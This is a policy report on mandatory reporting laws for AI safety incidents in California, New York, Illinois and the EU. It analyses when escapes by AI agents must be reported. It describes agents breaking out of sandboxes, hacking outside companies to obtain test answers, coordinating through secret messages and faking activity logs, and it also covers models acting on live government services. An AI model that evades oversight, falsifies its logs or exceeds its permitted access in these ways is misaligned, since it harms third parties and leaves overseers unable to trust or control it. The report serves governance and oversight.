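# Mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and how unreported incidents are judged

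## Incident reports, near misses and the ways a report can be missing

Mandatory reporting laws for AI safety incidents require developers of the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when one of their systems fails in certain dangerous ways. Such laws are in force in California and the European Union, and take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. They leave considerable gaps, so a developer may have an incident and not report it. Others then have to decide how much to blame the developer, often without knowing what it knew or what the law required.

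Most of the incidents behind the current debate involve AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers train and test agents in closed environments, and in 2026 agents repeatedly got out of them. In July, OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both cases appear in a Reuters explainer on disclosure law that CNA carried on 16 September 2026.

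### What a report is for

When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually holds the only full account of what happened: the instructions, the test settings and the log of each step. Outsiders see only the effects, if they see anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had set a model to fill out a practice copy of a United States government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that. Between May and August 2026, the department received 20 incomplete visa applications in this way and processed none of them. Consular officials presumably could not tell them from other incomplete applications. Only Anthropic was in a position to find out where they came from, and it reported the episode to the government itself.

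A report passes that knowledge to someone who lacks it. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in its slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). California's law also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident (the law firm Sidley has a copy of the act), though they have to know about the incident first.

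The most urgent use of a report is to protect the people affected by the incident. A company cannot close the hole an agent came through until it knows about the intrusion. Oversight is a slower use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that reporting lets the government monitor the situation if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. The slowest use is learning. Hoefer argues that as reports accumulate, people can learn from them how controls most often fail, what precautions work against those failures, and what kinds of alarming behaviour seldom do any harm. Evaluators could then test for behaviour that has actually occurred, and insurers would have some idea of which precautions reduce risk.

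Reports to authorities have so far contributed little to what the public knows about AI incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Nobody has a reliable count of the incidents that remain unknown. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote that developers had given roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, while his own tally was more than 80. He sells protection against such events and does not explain how he counted, so his tally is at best a hint that most cases are undisclosed.

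Reporting an incident can also create legal risk for the developer. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find it as useful as an engineer would. A developer therefore has a reason to stay silent even when it has nothing scandalous to hide.

### Incidents, near misses and two kinds of report

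An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or escaped or defeated the limits set for it. The visa applications count as an incident even though they caused no known harm, because the model left the practice environment and acted on a live government service.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, the TechRadar article explains, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. If an engineer had found the open connection before any model used it to attack a real company, the same mistake would have been a near miss.

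American federal agencies drew a similar line on 16 October 2026, in voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By that definition, an escape is an incident even if it harms nobody outside the developer. The agencies also opened channels for sharing near misses, because these can reveal a weakness several times before it causes harm. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses for the same reason.

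A confidential report goes to an authority and stays out of public view. Critical safety incident reports that developers file with California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential because the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts them from the state's public records law. Anyone can read a public report, such as the technical report that OpenAI published on the Hugging Face attack. One event can lead to both kinds of report, and OpenAI also notified the European authorities about this attack.

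### Which laws exist

California's SB 53 is already in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident and set reporting deadlines ranging from hours to days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a different category, the serious incident.

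As of early December 2026, when the latest accounts end, the United States had no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Some federal and state rules apply to particular consequences. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But according to CNA's explainer, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

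The White House has talked as though the law required more than it does. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force is not a regulator, and its recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September contains no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the dates they announced were for auditors, board committees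 and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers to report AI incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several related proposals. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the act, in part to expand incident reporting, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

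### Five situations that look alike from outside

Strictly, a non-report is an incident that nobody reported, whether or not the law required a report. People also use the term loosely for reports that are late or incomplete, or that they cannot see. When an outsider looks for a report and finds none, there are five possible situations, and they should not all be judged the same way.

**The developer did not notice.** On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days and could not have reported it during that time. An outsider can fairly question its monitoring, asking whether it kept adequate logs, whether anyone read them, and whether it had good reason to expect trouble from this kind of test. A developer that deliberately avoided looking would be far more culpable than one whose reasonable checks missed a single message.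 Anthropic told the police in early October, soon after it found the tip. The police nonetheless criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, which combines the long period before detection with the short one between detection and reporting.

**The developer noticed, and the law did not require a report.** Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, GovAI notes, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. OpenAI published an account anyway. Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months, while the TechRadar article, which counts from the breach in May,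 puts it at about four. If no law required a report, the legal complaint is against the legislators who set the threshold. The developer may still be morally at fault if somebody needed the information. Google's silence towards the public is much more serious if it had not already told the three companies.

**The developer noticed the incident and a report was due, but it made none.** This is what most people mean by a cover-up. There is no clear American example among the known breakouts, since none has clearly triggered a state duty to report. In Europe the doubt is about what the duty covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates the risk of underreporting with a May 2026 event involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and the June breach of an Australian government health portal. It urges a reading of the Act that keeps similar incidents from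 going unreported. Where a duty plainly applied, the omission breaks the law and should be penalized. The size of the penalty ought to depend on the state of mind behind the omission, so a lawyer who misreads an unclear definition in good faith should face a smaller one than a manager who knows a report is due and shelves it, even though the authority is missing a report in both cases.

**The report came late or left out a material fact.** OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after the breach. The delay was partly a failure to notice, since OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of that time. But after discovering it, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings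 before its internal investigation finished. The wait was understandable, because an early report is more likely to be wrong. How serious a late or incomplete report is depends on what the recipient could have done with the missing weeks or the missing fact. An incomplete report also carries a danger that silence does not, since an authority that thinks it has the whole story may stop asking. In another case, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the Act obliged OpenAI to report that attack at all.

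**The developer reported in confidence.** The authority has the report, but the public cannot see it. The developer has done what the law required, so accusing it of hiding the incident would be a mistake. Citizens may still object to the secrecy, but legislators chose it, and the authority is the body to ask about what happened next. Confidentiality also hurts honest developers, because unless the authority confirms that it received a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer filed one or kept quiet.

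### Why a missing report is an omission

In moral psychology, an omission is a failure to do something one could have done that would have prevented a harm or made it less likely. Someone who smells gas on the stairs and goes to bed without phoning the gas company has omitted to act, while someone who loosens the pipe has acted. Going to bed counts as an omission because the person knew of the danger and could have phoned. A neighbour who smelled nothing also failed to phone, but few people would blame him.

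Not reporting an incident has the same structure. The silence allows later harms but does not cause the original event, because the agent has already broken into the portal or sent the false tip. The victim keeps running the vulnerable system, the police may keep treating the false tip as a lead, and other developers run tests with the same flaw. A developer that knew of the event could have prevented some of this with a message. If the developer never noticed the event, the relevant omission is its earlier failure to look.

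Unlike the person on the stairs, who did not lay the leaking gas pipe, the developer built the agent, set its task and ran the test. Anyone judging the whole episode therefore has to separate that conduct from the silence that followed, because a developer may be badly at fault for the breach and blameless about the report, or the other way round. The distinction affects how severe the verdict is likely to be, because in experiments people tend to judge harm by inaction less harshly than equal harm by action, even when the intention is the same. Telling an inspector that no incident took place is an action, whereas saying nothing is an omission, even though it may leave the inspector believing the same thing.

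## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A developer that discovers an incident has to compare it with a legal definition to know whether a report is required. American state law and the EU AI Act define reportable events differently, and under both it is arguable whether the best-known case of 2026, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had to be reported. That case is a useful test because much about it is public, and because officials and lawyers have taken positions on the question.

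### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which follows OpenAI's account, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

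The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. One of the two models behind it was already public and the other was unreleased. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had breached its systems, but the public did not know whose models were responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

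### California's four branches

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident that involves one of their frontier models. This duty applies even if the model is unreleased, as one of OpenAI's was, and the state's reporting form must include whether the incident arose from internal use.

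Section 22757.11(d) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, any one of which is enough.

| Branch | What must have happened | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results | No death or injury |
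| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Nowhere near the required scale |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

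Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

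Only the catastrophe branch has large numerical thresholds. The branches for stolen weights and loss of control require at least one injury. If a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it under the weights branch until someone was hurt. Similarly, an agent could operate on the internet outside its developer's control for a month without triggering the loss-of-control branch, as long as nobody was hurt.

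The New York and Illinois laws do not change this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Fischer and Presta reached much the same conclusion in their comparison. In any case, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect in July, so California's was the only state definition that could have applied.

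### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so whether California required a report depends on the deception branch. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes his conclusion but gives no reasoning for it. The briefing paper for the hearing left out deception and summarised the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Under that summary, the intrusion would clearly not be reportable.

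Arnold and Llerena had already found this harder to decide in July. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available, and no public account covered whether they had tried to hide this. Arnold and Llerena thought the event arguably met the wording about evaluations. They considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and the event fell far short of the mass casualties or damage in the statute.

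On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation using access provided by OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

The faked logs supply the element of deception that was missing in July. Developers supervise agents largely by reading records of what they did, so an agent that falsifies those records is deceiving its developer in a fairly ordinary sense. The statute refers to deceptive "techniques", so nobody has to settle whether a model can intend to mislead. OpenAI could still argue that the agents' purpose was not the one the statute requires. If they altered the logs to satisfy the program that scored the test, OpenAI might say that they were cheating on the test, not trying to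 escape supervision. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI also used those logs for monitoring.

The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking. An April 2026 episode that KQED also describes shows where the exception might end. A researcher told an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send word once it was out. Mythos did so, then also built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had asked for. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic during the escape, the exception would probably cover that deception. The exception would be much harder to apply to what the model did afterwards.

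The remaining condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition of catastrophic risk lists. The incident met that definition except in scale, but the deception branch requires only that the manner of the deception demonstrate a material increase in the risk of reaching that scale.

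The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is the developer's estimate of the risk before the event, then discovering hundreds of agents coordinating in secret over several days would raise it substantially. If the baseline is the danger the model had posed all along, the event revealed a risk without adding to it. Arnold and Llerena rightly point out that almost any gain in capability raises catastrophic risk a little, so the statute must require more than that, or every new model would qualify. But concealment is different from a gain in capability, because an operator who cannot trust the logs will be slower to stop an attack, and that delay can let a small intrusion become a large one.

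METR's evidence therefore changes the answer from "probably not reportable" to "open". Snow's statement came 16 days before METR published, so it cannot be a judgment on the faked logs. The emergency services office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but does not address deception. The office's view is also not final, because the Attorney General enforces the act and has announced an investigation into the hack.

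The timing matters for other developers too. SB 53 ties the duty to discovery of the critical safety incident, and it has no express rule for an event that looks minor at first but is found weeks later to have involved deception. The sensible reading is that the developer has to reassess the event when new evidence appears, since otherwise a hasty first assessment would excuse it from reporting indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem with this kind of definition. Often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer and whether the event points to greater danger, yet the duty to report depends on the answers, and the report might be what prompts an investigation.

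### How the bill lost its wider definition

Legislators chose the emphasis on actual harm. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the amendments of 5 September 2025, which limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events in which harm has occurred. The amendments did not add a harm requirement to the deception category. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will advise the legislature on the law's scope from 2027.

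The change is hard to reconcile with the act's findings, which justify reporting as a way to keep authorities promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks. Arnold and Llerena argue that if only mass deaths or huge losses are reportable, the government will learn nothing new. They are right about the catastrophe branch but overstate the case against the others. If an escaped agent interfered with a hospital's systems and one patient was injured, the hospital might attribute the injury to an ordinary software fault, and a report from the developer would then give the authorities new information.

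Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both had reasons to accept a narrow definition. Trade groups including CalChamber and TechNet complained that even the 15-day deadline was too rigid, because a company may not know all the facts by then. Wiener told KQED in July that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that he still thought it was strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, which he wrote, would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can now test that claim. Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

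### The European definition

The EU also looks mainly at consequences, but on a much smaller scale. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
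- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two parts of the Act use this definition. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Testing a model's hacking ability is not one of the high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack even without the delay.

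The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 still matters because regulators may apply its assumptions to general-purpose models. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the draft assumed a single system causing a single event. It pointed to the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and stock prices collapsed within minutes. An attack by hundreds of agents over several days also fits that assumption poorly. The paper predicted that the guidance would become legally binding in August 2026, but Commission guidelines only set out how the Commission interprets the law, and a court can interpret it differently.

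The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify under Article 55 than under California's rules. Nobody died or fell ill, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Whether the attack infringed fundamental rights depends on whose data the agents reached, because protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. In July it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* later reported that Hugging Face had found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages, which makes an infringement less likely but doesn't rule it out. A regulator could also call the breach of the company's production systems serious harm to property, as the Act sets no minimum amount.

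The Code of Practice for general-purpose models strengthens the case for reporting. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promise to report, among other events, serious cybersecurity breaches connected with their models, including cyberattacks. An attack on another company's production servers easily fits that description. However, the Code cannot extend the Act, so a signatory that didn't report such a breach would break its promise but would break the law only if one of the four outcomes had also occurred. LawAI's article on European reporting, discussed in the previous section, argues for reading the Act broadly enough to close this gap.

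Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's briefing does not settle whether it had to report the event. A company may notify a regulator because it believes it must, or because it wants the regulator to hear the news from the company rather than the press.

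### Models still under test

All of this assumes that the Act covers the agents, which many lawyers doubt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues from these definitions that the duties on general-purpose models, including serious-incident reporting, begin only when the model reaches the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions.

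Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the Act differently. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading makes practical sense, because legislators probably exempted laboratory work on the expectation that it would stay in the laboratory, and people are no safer from an attack when the model behind it has not yet gone on sale.

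The text helps the official less than the purpose does. An agent that breaks into a server has affected the market, but nobody has made the model available for distribution or use there. The exception for real-world testing also fits poorly, because it concerns trials that a company deliberately sets up outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside it.

The Commission has stronger arguments for applying the Act to these incidents. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, and it would be strange to include development if the Act covered nothing before release. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. One of the two models in the Hugging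 Face attack was also already public. If OpenAI had put it on the European market before the test began, the exclusion for work before release would not cover that model. OpenAI might answer that the version under test, with its safety filters off, was not the product it had released. But if switching off a filter took a model outside the Act, the Act would not apply when the model was most dangerous.

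Neither argument helps with an agent that runs entirely on an unreleased model from a developer with nothing on the European market. This is rare for the large American developers, most of which already sell models in Europe. The difficult case for them is a new model that escapes while its predecessors are on sale, where the text favours the developer more than the Commission has admitted.

Even if the Commission won completely on testing, an escape would have to be reported as a serious incident only if it led to one of the four outcomes. By contrast, failing to assess risk can breach Article 55 even if no one is harmed.

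### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission has been gathering facts before the legal question is settled. On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, it gained the power to enforce them. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. With these requests, unlike incident reports, the regulator starts the process and chooses the questions.

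On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the same day that the office had sent requests but did not name the recipients.

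Accounts of the dates differ, and Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached the two companies in October. The Commission probably sent a general request in August and more specific ones in the autumn, which would fit the report in KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that each company had received two requests. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

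Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. The question about European victims may matter most, because a European victim would support the official's argument about effects on the EU market and might also meet the harm requirement for a serious incident.

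### Proposals for a wider trigger

Several proposals would each make reportable some events that current law misses. GovAI recommends adding near misses, but the effect would depend heavily on how they are defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines incidents by their effects, so an agent that escaped and did no damage would be only a near miss. Under the US federal guidance of October 2026, the same escape would be a control incident. A statute that covered "near misses" without defining them would leave developers to guess which definition applied.

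The Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company, so a lower harm threshold would have captured it without a near-miss rule. The near-miss rule is valuable for earlier events, before an agent has reached anyone else's systems. OpenAI also disclosed in July that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Such an escape may do no harm, so only a rule that doesn't require harm is sure to cover it.

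GovAI also wants reporting regimes to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In Europe, this would end most of the dispute over testing. It would change less in California, where the duty to report incidents already covers unreleased models. Large developers there must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena also support more attention to unreleased models, because developers will usually be running more capable systems internally than any they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

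Their most ambitious suggestion is to base reporting on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They would include information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattack, or shows a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack meets all three criteria, as would a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

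This trigger is weak because the developer has to judge what would surprise somebody else. Staff who have watched models cheat on tests for years may find an escape unremarkable, and a former OpenAI security employee told KQED that she had worked on this danger while at the company. A developer could therefore fail to report an event because it seemed familiar, or falsely use that as an excuse. A regulator could prove much more easily that an agent entered a third party's system without permission than that a company should have known the news would be surprising. A list of specific events would therefore work better as the enforceable rule, with the test of new information guiding revisions to the list. Arnold and Llerena are close to this position, since they want an agency to have narrow powers to refine the categories and drop kinds of event that it has come to understand.

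### The risk of too many reports

The main objection to a wider trigger is that it would overwhelm the authority with reports. California's emergency services office has to read whatever arrives, and the legislature estimated that the office's duties under SB 53 would cost in the low millions of dollars a year, even with the narrow definition. An office that received thousands of trivial notices might overlook a serious one. A wider trigger would also burden developers, because the engineers who write reports are often the people trying to contain the problem.

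The number of reports would depend on which events trigger the duty to report. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached another organisation's production systems. A duty limited to unauthorised access of that kind would produce very few reports. By contrast, Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to cheat in a closed test counted as a near miss, the authority could expect a very large number of reports, most of which would contain nothing new.

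Arnold and Llerena reply that the burden depends on the content and timing of reports as well as their number. The reports that state laws now require are short, so they can cover more events without adding much burden, and the narrow categories can be kept for heavier requirements. For most incidents, they would accept a slower schedule. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a brief notice first and a full report later. Companies could also combine and anonymise reports of minor events, so that a developer that looks hard for problems is not worse off than one that does not.

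This meets most of the objection, though it depends heavily on the authority's ability to use the information it gets. Arnold and Llerena concede that if the information stays in a state agency with little power, reporting brings its burdens without most of its benefits. A wider trigger is therefore worth adopting only if the authority has staff who can read the reports. If it does, the best arrangement is probably for developers to send a short, prompt notice whenever an agent gets past their controls or enters someone else's system, and periodic summaries of near misses. Developers would then no longer have to decide whether an event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk before reporting it.

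## Who files, by when, and what the public gets to see

A developer that concludes an event meets a legal definition of a reportable incident must report it to the right authority before a deadline. California, New York, Illinois and the EU each set their own rules for who files, how soon, and what the report must include. None of them gives the public a copy of the report.

### Who owes the report

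California requires the frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" (section 22757.13, in Counsel Stack's copy), so it doesn't matter who was running the model. If a hospital bought an agent built on a frontier model, and the agent escaped control and injured a patient, the model's developer would owe the report, not the hospital. The developer is also responsible for reporting incidents during tests by outside evaluators. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, Google would have had to make any report due to a state.

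The developer must report because it knows the model best, but an evaluator or customer will often learn of an event first. The developer's deadline runs from its own discovery, and section 22757.13 does not require an evaluator to notify the developer or the state. A developer can close this gap by contract, requiring evaluators and customers to pass on suspicious events within a day or two, but a developer that would rather not know can leave the clause out.

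The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point. Signatories promise to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to tell users, customers and companies that modify their models how to report an incident to the signatory or the AI Office. A signatory that first learned of an incident from a newspaper three months after it happened would have trouble arguing that it had kept its promise to look for incidents.

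California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Accounts differ on whether Illinois does too. The Illinois Senate Democrats, whose member sponsored the law, describe incident reporting as a duty of frontier developers in general, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it among the duties of large frontier developers.

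Once all these laws apply, a developer whose incident met every definition would have to notify at least five authorities: California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the Illinois emergency management agency, the Illinois Attorney General and the EU's AI Office.

### Reports from the public

In California, members of the public file confidentially through the same online portal as developers, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). New York and Illinois must set up similar channels.

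The California office must review the reports that developers submit but only "may" review those from the public, and New York's law makes the same distinction. The form is also hard for an outsider to complete because it must include the reasons the incident qualifies. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems, a reader could have given the date and a short description, but could not have shown that the agent ran on a frontier model or had deceived its developer. An employee or an outside evaluator could provide much better evidence, so the public channel will probably be more useful to insiders than to victims.

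### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the emergency services office.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four branches of that definition require harm to have happened. If an agent were out of control in a hospital's systems and likely to kill someone, the rule would not apply until the agent had hurt somebody, unless it had also deceived its developer. A sensible developer would warn the hospital anyway, but this part of the statute would not require it to.

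New York's RAISE Act ordinarily allows 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger.

The European periods depend on the kind of harm. Fortune (2026) attributed limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55 of the AI Act, but the article itself requires reports only "without undue delay". The day counts come from the Code of Practice, so they are commitments by the companies that signed it. A signatory must send its first report within:

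- two days, if its model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and the Code allows for exceptional circumstances. Signatories get twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because a company may need time to connect a death to its model, whereas an attack may still be spreading.

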